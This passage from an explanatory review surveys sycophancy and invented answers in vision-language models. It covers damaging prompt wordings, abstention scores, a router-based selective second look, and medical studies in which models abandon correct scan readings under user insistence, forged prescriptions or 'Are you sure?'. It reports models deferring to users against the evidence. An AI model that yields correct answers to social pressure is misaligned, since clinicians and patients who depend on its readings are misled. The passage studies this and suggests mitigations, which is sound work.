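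The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. But the question is literally about what "we" think, which the user has just stated, so a model that repeats X may have understood it correctly. The next most damaging wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

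Another remedy is to have the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) report in *SWAY* that this reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in text models, which still responded to real evidence. Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. In the kitchen example, the model would consider how it would have described the room if the user had said there were no animals in it.

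### Abstaining and looking again

A source can be right on average and still not detect when it is unreliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI (2026)* therefore requires a trustworthy system to identify and communicate its limits. If a model doesn't do this unprompted, the software around it can withhold doubtful answers or make the model process the image again.

Hong and Quan's blank-image scores can be used to choose which answers to withhold. Keeping the top half raised accuracy by an average of only 4.7 points, from about 71% to 76%, so a system that declined half of all questions would still be wrong on about a quarter of those it answered. Keeping a random half gave no improvement.

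The gains also varied widely, from 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the slight loss for Pixtral-12B. The scores can help even a model that often invents answers. Molmo2-4B gained 5.3 points, although it invented answers to 99.4% of the black images, more than Pixtral's 91.0%. The method also needs an extra run with a blank image and access to the model's output probabilities, which rules out many commercial systems.

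*From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, published in September 2026, describes a second look aimed directly at false premises. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends each token to a few of many small networks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before the model answers, the software finds the object's name in the question and records the router's probabilities at that word.
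2. A linear classifier uses these probabilities to estimate whether the object is absent from the picture.
3. If absence seems likely enough, the model receives the question again, with an instruction to check for the object and say so if it isn't there. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-30B on two photo collections, GQA and OBER. The last column is the probability that the object is present when the model answers as if it were. It is calculated from the other two columns using Bayes' rule, with a 50% prior probability that the object is present.

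| Photographs and method | Correct answer, object present | Invented answer, object absent | Probability that the object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, no second look | 96.3% | 62.8% | 61% |
| GQA, second look every time | 89.3% | 16.8% | 84% |
| GQA, selective second look | 95.5% | 17.5% | 85% |
| OBER, no second look | 100% | 33.2% | 75% |
| OBER, second look every time | 94.8% | 4.2% | 96% |
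| OBER, selective second look | 95.3% | 4.2% | 96% |

On GQA, looking again every time made the model less likely to recognize some objects that were there, and the classifier prevented most of this harm. The classifier was less useful on OBER because the researchers had set its threshold on GQA. It triggered a second look for 79 of the 115 OBER photographs that contained the object. Across both collections, these unnecessary second looks turned about 8% of the right answers wrong.

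The classifier separated pictures with and without the object almost perfectly on new GQA images, with an AUC of 0.9988, but its AUC on OBER was only 0.81. Even the GQA result may be misleading, because the pictures without the object were always the edited ones and the classifier could have learned to detect traces of editing. If so, it would do worse on unedited pictures without the object.

The evidence that a second look helps is firmer. When the instruction mentioned that the object might be absent, the model usually reported the absence correctly. The check is therefore very useful to a user, whether the model had missed the absence or only failed to mention it.

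### When a clinician disagrees with the scan

Medicine is a hard case because users often have a diagnosis in mind before they consult the model. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that standard medical tests assume a neutral user. Good results on those tests may not hold for users who already favor a diagnosis. Aranya and Desai (2026) compared six medical models in *To Agree or To Be Right?* and found that those least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic, according to Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) in *Conviction Without Evidence*.

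The most detailed measurements come from *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026), which tested four small open models on 400 yes-or-no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns, sometimes attaching a forged prescription. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. The rate was 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, the only one of the four fine-tuned for medicine. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true before such an argument, MedGemma's agreement would leave that chance almost unchanged, even if the model agreed with every user who was right.

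The forged prescription had opposite effects on different models. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of giving in from 45.9% to 89.6% when the user claimed no special authority, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 77.7% to 50.9% when the user cited specialists. A sentence in the instructions saying that all documents were synthetic and that no answer affected real care lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.8% to 47.3% in conversations with no document. These swings support Magnus's worry about error rates, because a hospital that measured how often a model gives in under one set of instructions could be badly wrong about the rate under another.

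Some replies reject the forged document but still adopt its answer. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B answers "No", in line with the prescription, then writes that the scan clearly shows both kidneys. When the instructions said that the documents were synthetic, this model gave in to a user with a prescription in 343 replies, and 220 of those also rejected the document. Such open contradiction was far more common here than in Islam and colleagues' study. It need not mean that the model was lying. The format required the answer before the explanation, so the model may have considered the scan properly only after committing itself, and a liar would avoid contradicting itself so openly. A clinician who reads the whole reply can see that something is wrong, but software that extracts only the "No" would lose the warning.

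These models have at most 8 billion parameters and were instructed not to refuse. But Felizzi and colleagues found similar deference in a frontier model that was allowed to abstain. They used 60 questions with images from the Italian state examination for physicians. When told that three specialists all favoured another answer, the model changed its own in 94.4% of cases, always to the answer the specialists supposedly gave. A second frontier model, tested on 38 of the questions, changed only 34.2% of its answers.

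A cautious clinician might instead ask, "Are you sure?", which offers no evidence and no alternative answer. When Felizzi and colleagues asked an Italian version of this question, the first model changed 62.5% of its answers. When they repeated the question for ten turns, the model changed its answer 7.4 times on average. With a blank in place of the image, it changed 51.8% of its answers, fewer than with the original image, so keeping an answer wasn't a sign that the model had used the image.

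Felizzi and colleagues report that 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong, and call such challenges actively harmful. But they counted these changes on questions chosen because the model had answered them correctly, so almost no change could have been an improvement. The figure doesn't show how often "Are you sure?" would lead the model to correct a wrong answer. Asking this is still a bad test, because when a model withdraws so many correct answers, a withdrawal gives the clinician little evidence that the answer was wrong.

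Abstention was not much more reliable. The model detected the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those confidently. It declined to answer only four to six questions, depending on the run, and under pressure it answered all of them. A hospital that relies on abstention should therefore record the model's first response and not overwrite it after later argument.

The clinician's judgement needs similar protection. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reports that doctors rely on AI second opinions too much in some cases and too little in others. The evidence favours having the clinician and the model each record a reading before seeing the other's. If the readings differ, the clinician should go back to the scan or ask a colleague, because a model's agreement after an argument is almost no evidence that the clinician is right.
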